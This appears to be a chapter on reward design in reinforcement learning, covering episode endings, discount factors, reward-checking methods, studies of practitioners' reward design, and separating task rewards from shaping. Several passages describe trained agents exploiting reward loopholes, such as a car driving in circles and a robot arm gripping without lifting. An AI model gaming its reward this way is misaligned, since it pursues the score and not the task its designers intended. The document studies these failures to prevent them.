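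For years the most popular software made this distinction easy to miss. OpenAI's Gym, a library that connects learning algorithms to environments, returned a single flag called "done" whenever an episode ended. A separate field recorded whether the cause was a time limit, but many users didn't know about it. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard algorithm, handled time limits correctly. Gym's developers wrote in Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* that most deep reinforcement learning implementations were wrong for this reason, though they gave no count.

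Gym 0.25 introduced separate flags for termination and truncation, which replaced the single "done" flag in version 0.26. Gymnasium, Gym's maintained successor, kept them. The developers had considered a version of "done" that carried the extra information, and a function that returned each step's discount factor, which is zero at a termination. They rejected both partly because old code would have kept running while treating truncations as terminations, and nobody would have been prompted to fix it. With two flags, old programs failed visibly. A programmer can still reintroduce the error in one line by merging the flags and using the result in the value target.

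Separate flags also don't help if the algorithm has no final state to bootstrap from. Fast simulators run thousands of copies of an environment and reset each one as soon as its episode ends, so the state they return already belongs to the next episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of simulated legged robots, describes this problem for SAC, which learns from stored experience. PPO can add an estimate of the missing value when it collects the data, because it uses the data immediately and then discards it. SAC may reuse a step much later, when that estimate is out of date, so it has to store the state from just before the reset and estimate that state's value again when it reuses the step. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, keeps that last observation for this purpose.

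The opposite mistake is to bootstrap past a real ending, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the most common bug in computing returns. When rewards are positive, this mistake gives a fallen robot the same value as one that is still walking. *rl-triton* (2026) explains that algorithms that add up rewards over many steps must stop the running sum at both kinds of ending, but set the next state's value to zero only at termination. These works don't measure how common the errors are now, so the four tutorials from 2022 remain weak evidence about current code.

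Even with correct targets, the length of the episode limit can change a benchmark result. Hundal and colleagues ran five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. The three best differed significantly from one another in nine games, partly because one used a library whose default episode limit was longer than the 108,000 frames the others allowed. When the researchers gave all three the same limit, the differences in three of the nine games were no longer significant. In Atlantis, the average score of the changed implementation fell from about 2.09 million to 0.85 million.

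A limit can also be too short for the reward to work at all. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a language model on arithmetic puzzles, where each written answer is an episode. A cap of 256 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) cut off every answer before the model finished, so there was nothing to score. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of answers were cut off and the average reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. The team says its first instinct in such a case would have been to debug the reward function.

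### The discount factor as a kind of ending

Discounting rewards by $\gamma$ per step gives the same expected return as leaving them undiscounted and ending the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of ending after each step, or an average episode length of 100 steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this equivalence to penalize an agent for breaking a constraint. The episode continues, but the discount factor for that step is reduced, with larger reductions for worse violations. Reducing it to zero is equivalent to terminating the episode.

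Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. For the car that is 50 steps from its destination, crashing is better when $\gamma = 0.99$, since the trip returns about −39.5 and the crash −10. When $\gamma = 0.9$, the trip returns about −9.95, so driving is slightly better. Knox describes a simpler case, a choice between two loops of the same length, where one gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives a reward of 2 one step later. The first is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and the second when it is above.

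Knox distinguishes the discount factor in the problem, which expresses how much later rewards matter to the designer, from the one in the algorithm, which makes learning more stable but trains the agent on a somewhat different objective. He reports that the algorithm's discount factor is usually 0.99 or less in deep reinforcement learning papers, and that he has never seen it set above 0.999. Pardo and colleagues' results with no discounting show why people are cautious about setting it higher, although giving the agent a clock removed much of the trouble.

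The difference can be large in practice. A self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second, with $\gamma = 0.99$, gives a reward 23 seconds away a tenth of its full weight, and one 69 seconds away a thousandth. Whatever happens a minute into the drive has almost no influence on what the car does now. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 stretches the 23 seconds to nearly four minutes. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, a 2026 paper, researchers deliberately planted the error in a treasure-hunting grid by setting $\gamma$ to 0.3 instead of 0.99, and the agent settled for small treasures nearby. (A reward tuned with one discount factor may also do badly with another, which is a form of overfitting.)

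Knox recommends leaving the discount out of the definition of any task that ends, and treating it as part of the algorithm. A task that never ends generally needs a discount to keep its returns finite, so the designer has to choose one as part of the task. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) apply the same separation to evaluation in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They say researchers should still report the undiscounted return when an agent uses a discount on a goal-reaching task that has none. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that takes 500 steps to reach the goal has a discounted return of −99.3, and one that takes 1,000 steps has −100.0. Their undiscounted returns are −500 and −1,000.

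## Checking a reward function before training

A designer who has a reward formula and a rule for ending episodes needs only arithmetic to work out what any given episode would earn. Knox and colleagues combine this arithmetic with careful reading in eight checks, which they tried on published rewards for self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning that the designer should look more closely.

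| Check | What the designer does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Marks every term that rewards a method, and looks for a proof or a good argument that it does no harm | A shaping term has neither |
| 2. Preference orderings | Picks two episodes that people agree on and calculates both returns | The worse episode has the higher return |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Finds the success rate at which a gamble and a safe default have equal returns | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
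| 4. Loopholes | Takes a bad episode from a trained agent and calculates its return with and without the bad part | The bad part adds to the return |
| 5. Missing attributes (warning) | Lists the outcomes that matter and looks for each in the reward | One is absent |
| 6. Redundant attributes (warning) | Looks for two terms that measure the same outcome | The reward counts something twice |
| 7. Trial-and-error design (warning) | Asks where the terms and weights came from | Somebody adjusted them until an agent trained well |
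| 8. Incomplete description (warning) | Writes out the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and what ends an episode | Something is missing |

A designer can do every check on paper except the fourth, which needs a trained agent. In the classic loophole, a car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. If the total reward for the drive is lower with the circles removed, the reward function encourages circling.

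The warnings may concern harmless things. An attribute may be missing because it hardly matters, and a reward tuned by trial and error may still state the task correctly.

### Comparing two episodes

Knox calls the second check the most powerful method he knows of. Suppose a car earns 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. If it makes four steps of progress before crashing, its return is 3, while a parked car gets 0. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward is wrong. Raising the crash penalty to 5 fixes this pair, but a car that makes ten steps of progress before crashing would still get 5, so it helps to check drives of several lengths.

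The check works just as well on the cube. Robosuite's dense reward gives about 1,250 to the arm that never lifts the cube, and about 900 to one that stays well away for 600 steps and then holds the cube up for the last 400.

A mismatch proves that the reward is flawed, but the flaw may not be serious. It probably is serious if people feel strongly about the pair, as they do about crashing.

### Putting a number on risk

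A reward can pass the second check even if its crash penalty is far too small. The third check is to compare a safe default with a gamble. In Knox's example, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, so the outcomes are in the right order. But a car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

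The *indifference point* is the success probability $p$ at which the gamble and the safe default have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here that gives $0 = 10p - 50(1-p)$, so $p = 5/6$. Driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

Few people have a feel for crashes per trip, so Knox and colleagues convert the result into distance. They assume that a crash happens halfway along the route:

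$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{route length}$$

With $p = 5/6$, there are five successful trips for each crash. On a 10 km route, that is 50 km of successful driving plus 5 km on the trip that crashed, or 55 km per collision.

For comparison, they estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions. Their lowest benchmark, for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, was roughly 2,000 km. They calculated it by dividing the distance for that age group by 37, a published estimate of the extra risk from alcohol. A designer can also choose a distance per collision and solve the formula for the crash return. On a 10 km route, requiring 2,000 km per collision means requiring 199.5 successes for each crash, so a crash would have to return −1,995 instead of −50 just to match the benchmark for drunk teenagers.

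Some training software can undo this work by clipping rewards to a fixed range. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to −1. If a parked car gets 0, the clipped reward then favours driving whenever the car succeeds more than half the time.

### The driving audit

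Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, including every one they had found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step, so they had to write to the researchers behind most of them.

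The length of a time step can matter a great deal. One paper's highway-driving reward gave up to 1 per step for speed and −10 for a collision, but the paper's first author didn't know how long a step lasted in simulated time. At 30 steps a second, which an audit assumed, the collision penalty cancels the reward from a third of a second at top speed.

Of the 19 rewards, 13 clearly included shaping, and two more arguably did. They encouraged cars to overtake, to steer straight at all times, or to keep away from other vehicles, and one penalized having the turn signal on. Eight of the 13 were among the papers studied in detail, and none of those eight said which terms were shaping. (Every team that described its design process, also eight, had tuned the reward by trial and error.)

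The researchers then calculated the returns for a car that crashes halfway and for one that stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten rewards, since a collision appeared impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. The table shows three of those seven, followed by the two that passed.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
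| CARLA driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Intersections with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the last row. Its own reward formula gives −2,342, which is also the figure that fits its final answer.)

The CARLA reward gave 1 point for each metre of progress. On the audit's reading, it could deduct at most 0.00002 for collision damage, plus 2 for ending up entirely in the wrong lane. A crash halfway along a 1 km route therefore lowers the total almost entirely by ending the episode, so the car misses the points for the other 500 metres. A crash ten metres from the destination would lose only about 12 points out of 1,003. Failing this check means that the car will accept a large risk of crashing for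 a small gain in progress. It doesn't mean that the car will learn to crash on purpose, because an agent that could drive perfectly would still do best by arriving safely.

The two rewards that passed the second check did badly on the third. With the reward for intersections, driving scored higher than not driving as long as the car covered at least 0.11 km per collision. For the crowd reward, the threshold was 1.02 km. Even with the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score higher than not driving at about 2,000 times the crash rate estimated for the drunk teenager.

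These figures depend on assumptions about speeds, routes, and how to score a parked car. The crowd reward penalizes time, so a car that stays still for the full two minutes gets −120. For the highway reward, the audit instead gave a car that never sets out a return of 0. Scoring the crowd reward the same way reverses its result, because even a perfect trip returns −31 and the best policy would be never to drive. The other eight still fail with a parked return of 0, although one of them was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

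The main objection to the third check is that a realistic crash penalty can teach a car not to move. With the −1,995 penalty, a car that succeeds on 99% of its trips has an expected return of about −10, so staying parked is better. An untrained car's expected return is far lower, and once it learns to stay still it gets no more practice. Some designers keep the penalty small so that the car keeps driving and learning.

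Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for this purpose depends on how well the car currently drives, so it would have to grow as the car improves, whereas the statement of the task should stay the same. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or keeping the true penalty in the task reward but starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value. This seems right, but they didn't test it, and they leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the checks.

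The audit covers only driving papers that are now at least six years old. Knox and colleagues suspect that the same flaws are common outside driving, but they base this on informal conversations and general experience, and they suggest applying the checks to many other tasks next. Their counts are therefore not evidence of how often rewards for robots or games fail.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

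Comparing pairs one at a time shows whether a reward is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two imperfect rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (a trajectory is the full record of an episode). A person ranks a set of episodes, or gambles between episodes, and the designer ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite:

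$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is called Kendall's tau-b.

The reward that returns 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash gives the gamble with a 10% chance of crashing an expected value of 4. A person would probably rank these as success, parked, gamble, crash, but the reward puts the gamble above parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

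A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise does worse. It still ranks the gamble above staying parked, and it also gives a crash and a parked car the same return. With $P = 4$, $Q = 1$ and $X_0 = 1$, the coefficient is $3/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.55.

The paper proves that the coefficient stays the same when a designer multiplies the reward by a positive constant or adds the same constant to it at every step. Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, also doesn't change the coefficient if the episodes being compared start in the same way. The proofs assume tasks that never end, so the result about added constants doesn't carry over to episodes of different lengths.

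The score is only as informative as the episodes in the set, so the researchers recommend varied episodes, such as those from agents partly trained on several different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, the grid with food and water in the corners, scores from 12 episodes correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. The formula also gives every pair the same weight, so a reward that orders 99 of 100 pairs correctly but ranks a crash above a parked car in the last pair scores 0.98. Designers should therefore still check the few most important pairs by hand.

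In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents in 65% of cases, compared with 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric itself, which made it unusually reliable.

### The Lunar Lander study

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting the reward's weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, with eight weights for features such as progress toward the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely. An expert had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return for both clips in each pair. Six of the 11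 also saw the coefficient.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and tested them on 125 landings. A landing counted as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

| Group | Success rate for each participant's reward | Mean | Average number of weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the coefficient | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.60, 0.17, 0 | 0.63 | 44 |
| Without it | 0.99, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 50 |

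The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload.

The difference in success is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the four participants who scored 0 without the coefficient had produced a perfect reward, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.2. The expert was also one of the researchers, and there was only one task. The coefficient probably helps, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it triples the success rate.

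The coefficient didn't reduce tinkering much either. Participants who had it made 5 to 89 changes, and those without it made 8 to 86. The researchers also had a program fit the weights directly to all 148 preferences, using a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the reward that comes with Lunar Lander.

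The individual results also show that agreement with a person's preferences isn't enough to train a good agent. One participant's reward scored 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad, while another scored 0.62 and always did. A third participant made a sparse reward by setting every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. Its coefficient was 0.73, among the higher scores in the study, but agents trained on it succeeded only 17% of the time. The coefficient doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward.

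### Measuring distance from a known reward

Other measures compare a reward with one the designer already knows to be correct. One is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues published in 2021. Muslimani and colleagues note that EPIC, like their own coefficient, gives a graded score and is unaffected by harmless changes such as potential-based shaping. EPIC needs little or no human judgment, whereas the coefficient needs somebody to rank episodes.

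However, a designer who already has a correct reward often has no need to check another one, so the measure is more useful when the correct reward is too sparse to learn from. For the cube, a designer could write the success flag first and then measure how far a dense version departs from it. The coefficient can also make this comparison, using the success flag's ranking in place of a person's. In driving, nobody has written down the correct reward, so human preferences are the only available reference.

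Known rewards are also useful for testing methods that write new ones. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that produces a reward without running any real or simulated episodes. Two language models discuss a description of the task, one playing the person who wants it done and the other a facilitator. They agree on a short list of measurable features and guess the range each could cover over an episode. For a pandemic lockdown policy, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules.

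The program then generates made-up episodes by drawing random totals for each feature, and asks which of two is better, for example few critical cases under a long strict lockdown or more under looser rules. It picks the pairs it is most uncertain about and fits the weights to the answers. It doesn't need real episodes, because a preference between two sets of totals is enough to constrain the weights.

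The researchers tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two known rewards for each. They scored the results by the coefficient on 500 held-out real episodes. In one experiment, a language model answered the questions after reading a realistic written description of the goals. For insulin dosing, this gave 0.85 on the reward that put health risks first and 0.89 on the one that emphasized cost. A language model that wrote the reward code directly from the same descriptions got 0.27 and 0.79. More detail didn't reliably help the direct approach, which scored 0.16 on the first insulin reward with no description and 0.21 with a very precise one. EARS did worse than direct prompting on one of the traffic rewards.

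In another experiment, the known reward supplied the preferences. It could not judge invented episodes, so the researchers fitted a substitute to its ranking of the same 500 episodes they used for scoring. This overlap may have inflated those results, but it does not affect the insulin figures above.

No people took part in either experiment. Some of the invented episodes may be physically impossible, and the researchers say it is an open question whether people can judge them sensibly. They didn't train any agents on the finished rewards because training in these environments takes a lot of computation, so the experiments don't show whether an agent could learn from them.

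## How designers add terms until training works

Few designers settle a reward on paper and then train once. Most work in a loop: they write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. The first version is usually a weighted sum of things they can measure:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f_i$ is a feature, such as the distance from the gripper to the cube, and each $w_i$ is its weight. If the trained arm hovers over the cube without closing its gripper, the designer can add a term for grasping. If it flings the cube, the designer can add a penalty for speed. The designer keeps adjusting the reward and retraining until the agent does well enough or time runs out.

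Each change responds to behaviour the designer has just seen under the conditions of one training run. In the slippery cube example, gripping the cube on the table earned a guaranteed 1.25 a step, while lifting averaged about 1.125 because it worked only half the time. A designer who sees the arm grip and never lift might double the lifting term from 1 to 2. A successful lift then earns 3.25 a step, lifting averages about 1.6, and the next arm trained learns to lift. But if the next cube is more slippery and the lift works one time in three, lifting averages about 1.1, and gripping is the best policy again. The designer has fitted the weight to the first cube, and nothing in the results from that cube shows it.

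Knox and colleagues object that a statement of the task shouldn't change to suit the agent training on it. They also suspect that designers train their final agent for longer than the ones they tuned with, in which case tuning doesn't show what the reward leads to after that much training. They accept trial and error for tuning a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the task reward. They also accept it when watching an agent teaches the designer something about the task itself, as long as the designer changes the reward only to reflect that. For example, a designer who sees the arm slam the cube down might realize that damage to the table matters.

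### How common the loop is

The eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues all worked this way, starting from a linear sum. Booth and colleagues found much the same outside driving. They surveyed 24 people from two companies' AI research divisions and two US universities, and 22 (92%) had refined their most recent reward by trial and error. Respondents could give several answers to most questions.

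| Answer | Respondents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Refined the reward by trial and error | 22 |
| Judged the reward by watching the agent after training | 18 |
| Judged it by plotting a performance metric | 15 |
| Judged it by plotting the return under the changing reward | 6 |
| Judged it by scoring example episodes | 2 |
| Changed the reward because performance had levelled off | 13 |
| Changed the algorithm or its settings for that reason | 11 |
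| Changed the reward to close a loophole | 7 |

Designers changed rewards more often because training had stalled than because an agent had exploited the reward. Only two people had scored example episodes, which is the easiest check a designer can do. The six who plotted the return while the reward was changing were using a poor guide to progress, since doubling every weight doubles the return even if the policy hasn't improved.

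The respondents' starting points also differ from the textbook advice. Fifteen began with a reward that somebody else had written, and 13 built in knowledge of how the agent should behave. Only ten began by specifying a performance objective.

The survey admitted only people who had designed a reward in the past year. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement learning research uses established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, so many researchers never go through the loop. With 24 respondents, the true share among people who do write rewards could plausibly be from about 75% to 98%.

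### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues also watched people design a reward. They used a version of Hungry-Thirsty, the grid on which Singh and colleagues had searched for good rewards. In this version an episode lasts 200 steps, walls separate some of the cells, and the food and water are in random corners. On each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks.

The creature is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. It can't eat while thirsty, and the task metric counts the steps on which it isn't hungry. A good strategy is therefore to eat until thirsty, walk to the water, drink once and walk back to the food.

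The reward depends only on whether the creature is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. Booth and colleagues write them in a fixed order:

$$[\text{hungry and thirsty},\ \text{only hungry},\ \text{only thirsty},\ \text{neither}]$$

The task reward can be [0, 0, 1, 1] or any other reward that gives the same number to both hungry states and a higher number to both of the others, such as [−1, −1, 1, 1], since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the task when every episode has the same length. Shaping begins when the two hungry states get different numbers. With [−1, −0.5, 1, 1], for example, the creature gains reward by drinking before it has ever eaten.

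### Thirty practitioners, one hour each

The 30 participants came from four US universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, and to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. After each run they could see graphs of the task metric and the return under their own reward, and a map of where the creature had spent its time. The designers of the ten best agents were to get a $10 bonus.

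Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 93% tried more than one. Training time probably limited this number, since fully training one agent took several minutes. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants never had to wait for an agent to train, and they made dozens of changes each on average.

Almost all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward, [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues also compared 107 rewards across algorithms, and the plain task reward was best for two of the algorithms.

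To test whether a submitted reward was valid, the researchers computed its optimal policy using the participant's own discount factor. They then compared how often a creature was not hungry under that policy and under the optimal policy for the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. Because they computed the policy directly, the result didn't depend on how well a learning algorithm performed. But a participant who chose a very low discount factor could fail the test even with reasonable reward values.

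| Grid | Valid with food and water close | Valid with them at opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 (5 steps apart at best, 16 at worst) | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4×4 (3 steps apart at best, 9 at worst) | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

(The researchers switched to the smaller grid after the first 12 participants had struggled.)

More than half of the participants therefore submitted a reward under which even a perfect learner would do the wrong thing in some layouts. The loop makes this mistake easy to miss. Each new agent got a new random layout, and a third of the possible layouts put food and water at opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. Those who did see one could still have misread the result, because an agent that stays at the water looks the same whether it has failed to learn or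 has learned the best policy for a bad reward.

Many participants who already had a valid reward kept editing it. By the researchers' test, 68% of those they could assess ended up with a reward overfitted to their algorithm or settings.

### Scoring states instead of returns

The researchers sorted the participants' spoken remarks into themes and found that 83% had simply ranked the four states by desirability. One of them, P28, gave −1 to the worst state, 1 to the best and −0.25 to being only hungry, then decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to the remaining state. Only 30% mentioned how reward accumulates or how often the creature would visit each state. Booth and colleagues consider this inattention to accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards.

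The ranking that Knox quotes, with 0.3 for being only hungry, came from participant P25. In the four-number notation it is [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The metric counts only hunger, but the reward rises by 1.3 when the hungry, thirsty creature drinks and by only 0.7 when it then eats.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4×4 grid. A creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry. If it is also thirsty on one step in ten, it averages

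$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.17$$

a step. (If constant drinking kept thirst away altogether, it would average 0.3.)

For a creature that makes trips to the food, three simplifying assumptions make the sum easy. It never becomes thirsty on the way out, it eats for ten steps before thirst strikes, and it then walks straight back, hungry and thirsty. The sum also leaves out discounting, the step spent drinking and the 200-step limit. One round trip takes 28 steps and averages

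$$\frac{9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 + 9 \times (-1)}{28} = \frac{3.7}{28} \approx 0.13$$

a step, so staying at the water is better. The first assumption is very generous to the trips, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only about 39%. If the creature has to turn back whenever thirst strikes on the way, a rough calculation puts the average for trips slightly below zero. Booth and colleagues' exact computation agrees that the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever.

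With the food three steps away, the trips earn about 0.49 per step by the same simplified sum, so the creature goes to eat. A reward can therefore be valid in one layout and invalid in another. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], staying at the water always earns nothing, so going to the food is better at any distance.

Thinking about how reward accumulates didn't always help. P23 explained that giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty is a mistake, because the creature would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. But P23 submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state. It was valid when food and water were close together and invalid when they were at opposite corners.

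Non-experts seem to make the same mistake. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier study by Knox and Stone, in which people trained an agent by giving it feedback. The trainers judged what the agent was doing at the moment and largely ignored how reward adds up over time.

Practitioners also have trouble seeing the problem in a finished reward. Muslimani and colleagues asked practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for this grid. The pairs came from the Booth study and included rewards that ranked states in this way. When shown only the reward functions, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Six participants spent longer on this condition than on the ones that included the alignment coefficient, and still chose worse. One participant said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

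### How far the findings carry

Most of the participants in the Booth study were students, including seven undergraduates, so some were experts only in a loose sense. An hour is also far less than anyone would spend on a reward for a real robot. Asking for four numbers, one per state, may have encouraged people to score states. Designers who write a formula from scratch might think differently, in ways the study didn't test. The percentages for how people reasoned depend on what they said aloud, so some may have thought about accumulation without mentioning it.

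In other respects, the study was easier than real reward design. The grid was tiny, and participants knew the exact task metric and could watch it on a graph. Booth and colleagues list the single domain and the known metric as limitations, and note that their method wouldn't readily transfer to tasks without such a metric. If practitioners can't reliably write four valid numbers under these conditions, they seem unlikely to do better with a dozen weights and no agreed metric, though more time and repeated testing would help them.

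The Lunar Lander study provides some support from a harder task. Its participants all had advanced degrees and worked with reinforcement learning, yet most of those who tuned without the alignment score ended up with rewards that never produced a successful landing. Lunar Lander's default reward has weights of very different sizes, so giving every feature the same weight doesn't work. But these participants never saw an agent train, and a low success rate could also come from a valid reward that is hard to learn from.

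Some evidence suggests that the weights on reward terms often need less careful tuning than this trial and error implies. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated human arm movements that combined a bonus for completing the task, a distance term and an effort penalty. Without the effort penalty, changing the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. When the simulated arm had to track a target, any bonus weight between 0.125 and 1 gave good performance and plausible movement. The arm failed when the effort penalty was too large, and the range of effort weights that worked depended on how the researchers modelled effort.

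The researchers conclude that designers in their field, where unstructured trial and error is also the norm, can choose from a fairly wide range of weights if they follow a few basic principles, though they may still need a few rounds of adjustment. This is compatible with the Hungry-Thirsty results. P25's reward failed because the creature could earn a steady positive reward without ever eating, not because a weight was slightly off. On the nine-step layout, raising the reward for eating from 1 to 1.1 would not have fixed it.

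## Keeping the task reward and the learning aid separate

To keep shaping from changing the task, Knox recommends writing two functions instead of one. The designer writes the task reward first, with no shaping in it, and checks it. If the agent can't learn from that, the designer adds a shaping reward as a separate function, and the agent trains on a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{task}} + \beta F$$

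$F$ is the shaping reward and $\beta$ is its weight. The designer then tunes only $F$ and $\beta$ by trial and error. Knox argues for this design but doesn't report an experiment on it.

The training program should log the return under each function on every run, and the designer should choose between saved versions of the agent (*checkpoints*) by the task metric. The logged shaping return should leave out $\beta$, so that a new weight doesn't move the curve by itself. It also helps to log each shaping term on its own. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, points out that every extra shaping term gives the agent something new to exploit, and separate logs show which one it is exploiting. (Three of the eight driving papers that Knox criticizes for mixing the two kinds of reward measured performance by the accumulated reward.)

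### Reading the two curves

Consider the slippery cube again, where gripping earns slightly more dense reward on average than trying to lift. Suppose the task reward is the success flag and the shaping reward is robosuite's dense reward, with $\beta = 1$. Training might go like this (an invented example):

| Training steps | Shaped return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 150 | 0 |
| 2 million | 600 | 0.20 |
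| 3 million | 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 4 million | 1,150 | 0.20 |
| 5 million | 1,240 | 0 |

The shaped return is the return under the training reward, and the success rate is the average task return.

For three million steps, the arm's shaped return and success rate both rise. Then it starts to grip the cube without lifting it, because that earns more shaped reward, and its success rate falls to zero while the shaped return keeps rising. A designer who logs only the shaped return would think training is going well and keep the last checkpoint, which never lifts the cube. Logging the success rate too lets the designer see that the reward is the problem and keep the checkpoint from three million steps.

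Knox calls a graph of the two returns an "overfit" plot. Other combinations have other likely explanations:

| Shaped return | Task return | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The shaping is helping |
| Rising | Stuck near zero | The agent is collecting shaping reward but hasn't reached the task, and may never reach it |
| Rising | Falling | The two rewards conflict, so go back to the best checkpoint and change the shaping |
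| Level | Rising | The shaping has probably done its job |
| Level | Level | The agent has stopped learning, or is already about as good as it can get |
| Falling | Falling | Training is unstable, so look at the algorithm before the reward |

Success rates are noisy, which makes the best checkpoint look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and the designer tests each one 20 times, the highest measured rate will be about 70% on average, just by luck. The designer should test the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes before reporting a number.

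### Fading the shaping reward

Separate functions also allow the designer to lower $\beta$ during training, so that the agent ends up learning from the task reward. The simplest schedule lowers $\beta$ in a straight line. *PhysEDA* (2026), a learning system for chip design, uses a cosine curve instead, which in its standard form is:

$$\beta(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

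Here $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the step at which $\beta$ reaches zero. At $t = T/4$, $\beta$ is 0.85, compared with 0.75 on a straight line. At $t = 3T/4$, it is 0.15, compared with 0.25. The shaping is therefore strong while the agent is exploring and fades out gently.

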